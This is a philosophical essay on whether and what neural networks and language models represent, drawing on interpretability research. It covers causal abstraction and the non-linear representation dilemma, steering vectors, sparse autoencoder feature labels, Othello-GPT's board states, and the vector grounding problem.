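Shea discusses an experiment that seems to fit this kind of interpretation. Mante and colleagues trained monkeys to watch moving red and green dots and to report either the main colour or the main direction of motion with an eye movement. A symbol on the screen showed which report would earn juice. Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both colour and motion, but only the relevant information had much effect on the monkey's choice. Shea argues that the activity represents both on every trial,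 and that a separate state, which follows the symbol, determines which one drives the choice. On Shea's account, saying that the activity represents only colour on colour trials and only motion on motion trials overlooks the difference that the same activity makes on the other trials.

Shea also accepts that some of these contents are indeterminate, which is different from a state having several contents. A state might represent *most of the dots are red* or *the moving surface is mostly red*, with no fact that settles which. In this experiment, though, the two candidates are true on the same trials, so the same trials count as mistakes by the monkey under either one.

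An opponent of content pluralism can extend Shea's strategy to other cases by arguing that the content stays fixed while the context changes how the system uses it. This works well for the monkeys because the activity still carries information about colour on motion trials. It would work less well for a direction that stopped tracking one thing and began to track another.

### Errors that disappear

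Content pluralism makes it easy to explain away mistakes. Suppose a truth direction classifies 188 of 200 statements correctly. A pluralist could assign the other 12 to a separate regime and say that the direction represents falsehood there, which would raise its score to 200 out of 200. The same could be done with any set of errors. This is the disjunction problem again, except that the frog's state would represent *fly* when a fly triggers it and *bee* when a bee does.

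Pluralism also risks becoming a form of deflationism, because someone has to decide which consumers and regimes to distinguish. If researchers decide according to what they want to explain, they supply the content, as Egan says they do even in Shea's theory. *Use and usability* comes close to accepting the deflationist's conclusion, since it holds that the tasks we take a system to be performing affect the representations we attribute to it.

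A pluralist can reply that independent facts must fix the kinds of content in advance. The researcher has to identify each consumer or regime without looking at which cases the direction classifies correctly, and then say what content the state has there and why. Any later mismatch counts as an error. In the monkey experiment, the symbol on the screen is a suitable way to mark a regime, because we can see which symbol is showing without knowing anything about the dots or the monkey's choice. "The 12 statements that the direction misclassified" is not a suitable way to mark one, because we have to know the direction's errors to pick those statements out.

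For the two heads in the film example, copies of the model saved during training might show that one head came to rely on the direction because it helped to match tone, and the other because it helped to predict ratings. The researcher could then change the projection that each head receives, one head at a time. For the sarcastic review, lowering the projection should improve the star prediction when it is done to the ratings head, but worsen the match in tone when it is done to the tone head. If lowering it helped both heads, there would be little reason to think the direction has two contents.

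Stating the regimes before an experiment isn't enough, because a researcher can choose arbitrary regimes then too. The pluralist also needs the functions to exist independently of the researcher. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage but may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both speeds are real whichever one we mention. Similarly, the sentiment state would be correct relative to one head and mistaken relative to the other, whatever the researcher wanted to explain.

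This reply answers both objections, but it means that the question of whether the state is mistaken has no answer unless a consumer is specified. It also makes content pluralism much harder to establish, because the pluralist must show that the two consumers or regimes have different functions. Neither the monkeys nor the place cells clearly provide such a case. Without one, the simpler explanation is that the state has a single content, which the system uses in different ways or sometimes gets wrong.

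## Whether content can be ascribed too easily

If researchers could find almost any content in almost any network, finding a particular one would show very little. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised the same worry about computation, arguing that naive accounts count ordinary objects as performing far too many computations. On one such account, an object runs a program whenever we can pair its successive physical states with the program's successive steps. A rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of slightly different states, and we can pair these with the steps of a chess program, so the account implies that the rock is playing chess.

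The usual reply is that the rock has the wrong causal structure. If the opponent had moved a different piece, the program would have taken a different step, but the rock would have warmed up in the same way. David Chalmers and others therefore required an object's parts to affect one another as the program's parts do, including in situations that never arise. Interpretability researchers now have a precise version of this requirement, called causal abstraction, but a theorem from 2025 shows that it is still too easy to satisfy unless we limit how we describe the network.

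### Matching a network to an algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard treat both a network, *L*, and an algorithm, *H*, as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with rules that fix the value of each one from the values of others. In a network the variables are the numbers it computes, and in an algorithm they are the steps towards an answer. An intervention *i* overrides some of the rules, for instance by holding one variable at a chosen value. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

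τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

Here "Run" means working out every variable's value, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both must give the same state of the algorithm.

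Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. In an obvious algorithm, *B*₁ records whether the first pair matches, *B*₂ records whether the second does, and the answer *C* is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree.

A small network can do the same task with four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1. It uses a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The first layer has four units:

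ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

Let *p* be the sum of the first two units and *q* the sum of the other two. Then *p* is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and *q* does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output is

*y* = ReLU(ReLU(*p* − *q*) + ReLU(*q* − *p*) − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*),

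and we read 0 as "yes" and anything higher as "no".

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Differs | Matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Matches | Differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Differs | Differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

If the minus signs before 0.99 were plus signs, *y* would be 1.98 in the last row, and the network would wrongly answer "no".

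To match the algorithm to the network, we set *B*₁ to "matches" when the first two units are equal and define *B*₂ likewise. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is "no". While the network is running, we replace its first two units with the values they would have for the inputs 1, 0. Now *p* and *q* are both 1, and the answer changes to "yes". In the algorithm, the same change sets *B*₁ to "differs", which agrees with *B*₂, so *C* also becomes "yes". Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Every such swap in this network gives the same answer as the corresponding change in the algorithm.

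If the third and fourth inputs stand for facial expressions, the third and fourth units together can naturally be interpreted as representing whether two faces have the same expression. This interpretation depends on the match between the network and the algorithm. If a different algorithm matches the network just as well, the same units may be assigned different content or none.

### Redrawing the variables

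The toy network is tidy because someone designed it. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they could not match the algorithm to groups of individual neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, which let them match the algorithm's variables to directions instead of neurons.

A rotation seems harmless, but other ways of redefining the variables are less so. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two internal variables. *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, and *D*₂ is the final answer, computed from all four inputs at once. The output copies *D*₂, and *D*₁ has no effect on it. No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches. But if we define *B*₂ as "matches" whenever *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree, it always has the right value, and the circuit counts as running the three-step algorithm.

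This is odd because an intervention that sets *B*₁ to "differs" has to change *D*₁ and also rewrite the rule for *D*₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. That seems more like rebuilding the circuit than finding out how it works. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit runs the algorithm in a minimal sense, since we can use the new description to control it, but they deny that every such claim explains much.

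### A theorem that makes every algorithm fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far redrawing can go. They allow any reversible redrawing of the activations at each layer, however complicated, and call it an alignment map. They permit only interventions that set variables to values the model could reach through its inputs or through other such interventions. Under these rules, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four more assumptions:

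- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and a spare unit in each layer.

The proof works because each input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough map can therefore use the activation to find the value that any step of the algorithm should have for that input. It puts this value in the unit reserved for the step and the remaining information in the spare unit. If someone then changes the value, the map converts the altered contents of the units into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The assumptions guarantee that such an activation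 exists. The map can therefore supply the algorithm's steps even if the network doesn't carry them out.

The theorem applies only when the algorithm and the network give the same answers, so it doesn't imply that a network for comparing shapes also plays chess. But it removes the distinction between different ways of solving the same task, and interpretability researchers usually want to discover which way a network uses. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it.

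Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps from examples. They scored each map by how often the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's. On the task with two pairs, linear maps fitted the three-step algorithm much worse at the third layer of a trained network than at earlier layers. Flexible non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so the poor linear fit need not mean that the network had finished with those variables by the third layer. The most flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. However, every kind of map scored about 50 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, on an algorithm whose only intermediate step is to copy the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

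The other task was indirect object identification. A model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango in a bar. The next sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on models of every size before any training. The most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training, around 3,000 steps before the largest model began to learn the task.

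These scores show that a network that has learned nothing can get a perfect score on interchange interventions. Causal abstraction was supposed to improve on probes by showing what a model uses, but a flexible map can supply the structure the researcher hoped to find.

### Which restrictions are principled

The obvious response is to restrict which maps we allow. But if we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that the network encodes in other ways, and if we allow all maps, we learn nothing from the method. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

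One reason to prefer linear maps, besides their ease of use, is that a layer can easily pick up information that a linear map can isolate, because it begins by multiplying its inputs by matrices (apart from some rescaling). But the layer then applies non-linear steps, so it may pick up other information too. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its order of magnitude to store the symbol's position, so no linear map can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pre-trained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. However, most researchers have searched with linear methods, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

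The results on Pythia give some support for restricting the maps to linear ones. In the largest model, the linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the restriction from it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. The restriction seems principled where we have evidence about what the next layer reads, but adopting it as a general rule seems merely convenient.

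We could instead prefer simpler maps, or simpler algorithms. Researchers who use probes have long faced the same choice, because a complicated probe may memorise answers rather than find them in the activations. They have proposed several ways of weighing accuracy against complexity but have not agreed on one.

Simplicity matters to philosophers because misrepresentation may depend on it. Suppose a network nearly always follows the three-step algorithm but treats one particular pair of different shapes as matching. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but a second algorithm, which differs only in counting that pair as a match, fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. This is a new form of the disjunction problem. We can count the pair as an error if we prefer the simpler algorithm, but we need a reason to prefer it. Geiger, Harding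 and Icard suggest that learning favours compact solutions. If so, simplicity is evidence of what the network learned and not only a matter of taste, although a general tendency can't settle every case.

Generalisation to new cases is the best of these tests. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, and can also tell up from down, we should expect her to succeed with pairs of arrows. A map that has memorised particular cases gives us no reason to expect success on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it scored poorly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a more encouraging study, in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Doing so helped them predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

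A researcher still has to decide how new the cases must be. The perfect scores on untrained models came from test examples that were not used to train the maps, so holding back some examples is not enough. New names are a fair test of indirect object identification because the task does not depend on particular names. For a supposed truth direction, it is harder to say which new statements belong to the same task, and the answer may depend on what we want to explain.

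A realist can require that content depend on training history, since an untrained network has no selected functions. This excludes the most embarrassing cases, those of untrained networks, but the theorem still applies to trained networks that solve the task. The realist also needs evidence that training kept certain internal steps because they helped, not just that it kept a network that gives the right answers.

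Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a pragmatic conclusion. They keep the permissive definition of running an algorithm and let our explanatory aims decide which of the many true claims are worth making. Some interpretability researchers are pragmatic in a different way, and judge their methods by measurable success on useful tasks instead of by whether the methods explain the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that such researchers still need to know when a success will carry over to new conditions. They compare a model's internal structure to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, so that telling them apart takes a magnet. Similarly, our experiments can narrow the possible explanations of a model to several that fit the results equally well, and a new kind of experiment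 may distinguish between them. One filing is magnetised whether or not anyone has a magnet, so the comparison supports realism about content more than pragmatism.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

The vehicle may be as hard to identify as the algorithm. Suppose the later layers of a model use an activation (*a*, *b*) only through the sum 2*a* + *b*. Adding (1, 0), (0, 2) or (2, −2) to the activation raises this sum by 2. These vectors point in different directions but have the same effect on the later layers, because they differ by multiples of (1, −2), and adding such a multiple leaves the sum unchanged. We therefore could not use steering experiments to determine which of them is "the" direction for whatever the sum controls.

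In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that real models are like this. They prove that if a direction has no effect on a model's output, adding any amount of it to a steering vector produces an equivalent vector. The proof assumes steering weak enough for its effect to be proportional to its strength. It also requires a direction that has no effect for any prompt, and such a direction may not exist. They found that activations in a Llama model varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But a dimension along which activations barely vary may still affect the output when steering pushes along it, and they acknowledge that they have not ruled this out.

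They also tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models, Llama and Qwen. They built each vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then compared its effect on 100 new prompts with and without an added random direction at right angles to it. Other models scored each output for the trait. The effect size, which is the difference between the average scores divided by their spread, averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen over ten random directions. By convention, an effect size below 0.2 is negligible.

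Another test compared two ways of extracting a vector from the same prompts. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 for these pairs, yet no effect size reached 0.27. However, the effect size compares the two vectors with each other and not with an unsteered model, so a small value could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

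Other results suggest that the vectors are not equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far steering moved the model's scores for possible next tokens, and how much further those scores moved when they added a random direction of the same length. The extra movement was between 54 and 105 per cent of the original movement, so the random direction had a substantial effect on the model, even though it hardly changed the scores for politeness or formality. In a test with different kinds of prompts, some effect sizes also rose to about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy scoring, but noise would normally reduce effect sizes, since it increases the spread.

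The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Vectors that seem to have the same effect on one trait can differ in their other effects, so researchers who test only politeness can't conclude that they have found the model's politeness direction. More thorough tests might distinguish the candidates. The toy example shows that some candidates may be impossible to distinguish even in principle, in which case it seems better to call the sum the vehicle than to choose one of the vectors.

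### Steering along a random direction

An effective steering vector need not have represented anything relevant before the steering began. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaced the fixed steering strength α with one that depends on the activation *h*:

α = *c* · *h* + *b*.

At each layer, they learned the vector *c* and the number *b* from ten examples of the desired behaviour, without changing the model's weights. They tested this on 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step arithmetic and writing code, using 50 prompts for each. They normally added a direction taken from a probe, but they also tried random directions and single entries of the activation. They then checked how well each direction detected the relevant concept. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of their four models, are typical in most respects.

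| Direction added | Success with fixed strength | Success with varying strength | Accuracy in detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | 65.1% | 86.5% | 96.1% |
| Random | 32.0% | 72.4% | 66.4% |
| A single entry | 29.0% | 64.0% | 66.6% |

The last column averages over all layers, and guessing would score about 50 per cent there. In this model, a random direction with varying strength did better than the probe's direction with fixed strength, but it did not in the other three models. Random directions with varying strength were competitive with the probe's directions on six of the 11 tasks.

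The experiment does not show that a random direction represents translation. The learned rule uses the activation to set the strength of the steering, and examples of the task shaped this rule. Similarly, an operator can send Morse code with almost any lamp, but that is no evidence of what the lamp meant before. The experiment is good evidence against treating successful steering as proof of content, especially when researchers have tuned the steering on examples of the behaviour they want.

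The last column suggests a better test, which is whether the same direction both detects the concept and changes the behaviour. A probe's direction does both, whereas a random direction detects the concept unreliably. This difference shrinks if we choose the best layer for each task, where random directions reach 92 per cent in this model, against 99 per cent for the probe's. A realist should therefore require the same direction to pass both parts of the test across many layers and prompts, without the help of a learned rule.

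### Features that do not fit their labels

Sparse autoencoders find directions without a concept being specified in advance, but the labels given to those directions can still be wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined publicly available autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 features. Another language model had generated the labels from texts on which each feature was active.

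Some labels fit their features well. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues increased it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But a feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently tracked the letters "coff". Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on 96.67 per cent of tokens.

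Ronge and colleagues also found five features in a single layer whose labels concerned coffee. For each label they chose ten words that should suit it especially well, such as "WiFi" for a feature about cafés. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have responded most strongly, relative to the others, to its own list. Only two of the five did. Across layers, three features shared the label "references to coffee" but responded to different words and had different effects on the output.

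They chose these cases to show what can go wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. A bad label doesn't show that a feature has no content. The coffin example counts against the worry that content is too easy to ascribe, because one simple test refuted the label "coffee" and favoured "coff". The five overlapping features are more troubling, because we can't find out by relabelling them whether the model has five vehicles there or one that the autoencoder has split.

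Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the features an autoencoder finds are not the only way to break down a model's activity. They cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which separately trained autoencoders found different features but the same subspaces, which are flat regions such as lines or planes. If this result holds widely, subspaces are better candidates for vehicles of content than individual features are. Labelling features can't replace comparing autoencoders in this way, because automatic labelling can score well even on random structure, according to Joshi and colleagues.

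### What this costs each position

Realists can no longer treat a successful intervention, or a perfect match with an algorithm, as enough to establish content. Appealing to Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence is not enough either, because a flexible map can make almost any correspondence look exploited. Realists need restrictions that come from the network itself, such as evidence about what information later layers use, what training selected and which new cases the network handles. They may also have to ascribe content to a subspace, or to a group of equivalent vectors, instead of to a single direction. This makes realism harder to establish in particular cases, but the theorem does not show that it is false.

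Eliminativists have much the same problem. The theorem concerns which causal descriptions fit a network, not content, and eliminativists rely on causal descriptions when they restate findings about grammatical number or sentiment. If unrestricted maps make "the model represents whether the pairs match" trivial, they also make "a variable for whether the pairs match mediates the answer" trivial. If an eliminativist restricts the maps to keep the causal claim, realists can use the same restrictions.

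Deflationists already accept that several glosses may fit one state, but a surplus of vehicles is a problem for them, because Egan's view requires the vehicles to be real whatever content we ascribe to them. Her mapping from physical states to computational ones may ignore only differences that don't matter to how the system works, and the alignment maps in the theorem do far more than that. So deflationists, too, need to restrict which maps are allowed. They can't let the explainer's purposes set the restriction, because the vehicles would then be part of the gloss.

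Pluralists risk counting every extra match as support. If the vectors for five coffee features differ only in a component that has no effect, they are one vehicle described in five ways. If three algorithms fit a network only through a memorising map, we have no reason to ascribe three sets of contents to its states. A pluralist has to show that two candidate contents lead to different predictions and that both predictions hold for the network, for instance when different parts of it use the same state on new inputs.

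## Whether the content concerns text, the world or human opinion

Suppose that a language model's activations have a large component along one direction whenever a passage is about Paris, and that later layers rely on that direction. The direction might represent the city, the word "Paris" or what people say about the city. These contents differ in what would make them correct. If every guidebook gives the wrong date for a bridge in Paris, a state that follows the guidebooks is wrong if it represents the bridge, but right if it represents what people say about the bridge.

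### Why correlation cannot decide

We can separate the word from the city using text alone. If projections onto the direction are high for "the French capital" but low for "Paris, Texas" and for the Trojan prince Paris, the direction isn't following the word. It is harder to separate the city from what people write about it, because a model trained only on text learns about the city only through what people have written. We can picture the connection as a chain:

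facts → writers' beliefs → text → activation.

This is a simplification, since weather stations, for example, produce text without anyone forming a belief first. But in any such chain, once training has fixed the weights, the facts can affect an activation only by affecting the text that the model is processing. A theorem called the data processing inequality then implies that

*I*(activation, facts) ≤ *I*(activation, beliefs) ≤ *I*(activation, text),

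where *I* is mutual information. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, the text would therefore always win, or at least tie. But a similar chain runs from a fly through the light on a frog's retina to the frog's brain, so the same rule would favour the light over the fly. Anyone who thinks that frogs can represent flies has to reject it.

Cases where facts and beliefs differ can show that a state follows the guidebooks' date instead of the real one. They don't settle whether the state misrepresents the bridge's age or correctly represents what people write. This is the disjunction problem again, and to solve it we need to know what the state is supposed to follow.

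### Othello-GPT

Board games simplify the problem because a record of the moves determines the position, regardless of anyone's opinion. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's pieces in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour, so a piece's colour can depend on much of the game so far.

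In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares on which players can place a piece. The training data contained no description of the rules, the board or which squares were neighbours. Before training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was almost always legal.

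They then looked for the board in the model's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly, but non-linear probes had the 1.7 per cent error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. The same kind of non-linear probe was wrong more than 25 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the probe's accuracy didn't come from the probe alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

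To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one piece had changed colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, errors averaged 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised what follows such boards, because no game in its training data contained one.

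### Mine or black

The conclusion about non-linearity depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes succeed with the labels "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes work even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

Simple arithmetic explains why the labels matter. Let *m* be +1 if a piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour of the piece, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

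*b* = *m* × *t*.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply them, so it can recover the colour. This may also explain why linear probes for colour never got above 75 per cent accuracy. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but was at chance on the colour of the pieces would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

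The activations therefore carry information about both ownership and colour, so we need other facts to decide which one the direction represents. Four such facts favour MINE.

The first is the effect of steering. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the model's activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, to erase a piece, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. On any single turn, changing "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing one colour to the other, so we can't tell from a single turn which content the direction has. But the same vector has to make a piece count as black on Black's turn and white on White's, so its effect is constant across turns when described in terms of ownership, but not colour.

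The way the model gathers information also fits MINE. Some of its attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. Since the players take turns, each of these heads switches between Black's moves and White's at each token.

Third, the next layer can read *m* easily, as a linear probe can, but would need extra steps to compute *b*. Finally, the rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a model that tracks ownership needs only one rule for legal moves ("trap your pieces between mine"), whereas a model that tracks colour needs one for Black and another for White. Training would probably favour tracking ownership because it is simpler.

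Here the evidence settled what a state represents, and the answer wasn't the one people would naturally have chosen. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and suggest that some of a model's contents may not match any human concept, because models have unusual training histories. MINE is a mild example, since we can easily understand it once someone points it out.

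### Board or transcript

Both MINE and BLACK concern the board, so choosing between them doesn't show that the model represents a board rather than patterns in lists of moves. It is also unclear what the board would be, since a program generated the 20 million games and no one played them on a real board. The "world" the model might represent is an abstract position that we can calculate from the transcript.

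The two interpretations are hard to tell apart for the "empty" direction. Pieces in Othello can change colour but never leave the board, so a square that starts empty stays empty until its token appears in the transcript. Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used. The vectors that carry this information point nearly opposite to the "empty" directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. After the first layer's attention, the probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. *A4 is empty* and *the token A4 has not occurred* describe this state equally simply, and the experiments give no reason to prefer the description about the board.

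MINE is different, because whether the piece on A4 is mine depends on who placed it and how many times it has been flipped since, and each flip depended on the position at that moment. We could state this as a condition on the list of tokens, but only by reconstructing the board. The unreachable boards are also evidence against the view that the state represents the transcript. No list of legal moves produces such a board, so there is no fact about the moves for the state to represent, yet the model's predictions follow the altered board almost perfectly. A defender of the transcript view could reply that the altered state misrepresents the moves. But the state would then have to represent an impossible list of moves, which seems a less natural description than saying it represents an unusual board.

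Evidence that the model represents single squares doesn't show that it has one coherent model of the whole board. Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the board first and then the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, they often found that it predicted the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than it computed the correct board. The model may use shortcuts late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. It still uses the board to some extent then, since changing a square in its representation late in the game reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

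Millière and Buckner cite two studies from 2024 which suggest Othello-GPT has learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. One rule might be that A4 is a likely move if B4 is yours and C4 is mine. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such rules using decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. It checks the trees against probes for who holds a square, whether its piece has just been captured and whether someone has just played there.

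These findings weaken the claim that Othello-GPT has a map of the board whose overall structure guides its moves. They count less against the claim that it represents individual squares, because the example rule works only if something in the model tracks who holds B4 and C4. A rule that is only usually reliable may also set one of these internal states wrongly, and a realist can then say the model misrepresents that square.

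### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything if the computer connects them only to other symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up each word, but finds only more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version of this problem for language models the vector grounding problem. They ask how vectors that a model only does arithmetic on can be about anything in the world without people interpreting them.

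Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the sceptical answer in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to reply, but it has never encountered a coconut or a tree. Its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the connection to the world may be indirect. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model could likewise be connected to the world through the people whose writing it learned from. They argue that cameras or robot bodies would not solve the problem by themselves. Linking words to images only connects one set of vectors to another, and we would still have to explain what the images represent.

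An indirect connection gives a state information about uranium, but to represent uranium the state must also have the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so, such as giving accurate answers. They give two arguments that training can produce ultimate functions that concern the world.

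Their main argument is about post-training. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. It will tend to keep internal states that help the model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model needn't be very accurate, provided training kept the states because they carried information about the facts.

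The other argument concerns pre-training, and they hold it more tentatively. There are far more descriptions than situations. If each of ten situations has 1,000 descriptions, a model could memorise what follows each of the 10,000, or learn to recognise the ten situations and predict what tends to follow each one. The second method needs much less storage, so training should favour states that track the situations. Their best example is Othello-GPT, and they expect such states only in limited domains, since ordinary text seldom follows rules as strict as Othello's.

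Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), objects to the argument from post-training. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if post-training, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether a model's states are about the world, when pre-training accounts for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states have content. Simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive outputs without having such states.

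That answer to the objection seems right, but it is limited because post-training can give a function only to states that it creates or helps to preserve. The algorithm usually keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* cites evidence that fine-tuning has less effect on a model's first layers. A state in those layers might look the same before and after post-training, with no evidence that the raters' choices helped to preserve it.

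Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that if pre-training alone happened to give a model exactly the same weights as a chatbot, the model would lack any content that the chatbot has because of its raters.

### What training selects for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument but concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together. It argues that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers. On this view, a chatbot's states concern at most what people think about Paris, not the city itself.

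Both sides agree that training selects some states and that the reason a state was selected fixes its content. They disagree about whether training can select a state for tracking something more distant than what the training signal measures. That signal measures how well the model predicted a token in pre-training, and whether a rater liked an answer in post-training. If training can't do this, the states concern tokens at first and raters' opinions later, but if it can, they may concern whatever makes the tokens predictable or the opinions correct.

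Once we know the ratings, the facts make no further difference to the weights. This alone can't show that the model's states represent the ratings rather than the facts, because every process of selection has some last step. A similar argument would apply to the frog. Once we know what nutrients reached its blood, it makes no further difference to its survival that they came from a fly.

The better argument for the challenge is based on raters' systematic mistakes. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and choose the true answer in 950 cases and a popular myth in the other 50. A state that followed popular opinion would match all 1,000 ratings, while a state that followed the truth would match only 950. If the model could develop either state, training would favour the one that followed opinion because of the 50 cases where opinion was wrong.

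But if the 50 mistakes were careless slips with no pattern, no state could predict them, so following popular opinion would have no advantage over following the truth. The raters would be more like a noisy measuring instrument, and it seems reasonable to say that training selected the state for following the facts. Whether fine-tuning redirects states towards human beliefs may therefore depend on the kinds of mistakes raters make, and the answer could differ by subject.

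The word "redirects" also implies that fine-tuning changes what the states represent, when it might only change how the model uses them. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes post-training as changing a language model's readout, which is how a question turns an internal state into an answer. If that is the main change, a state could carry the same information before and after post-training but contribute to different answers. This wouldn't refute the challenge, since a state that survives because of a new use may acquire a new function. But supporters of the challenge would need to show that the new use explains why the state survived.

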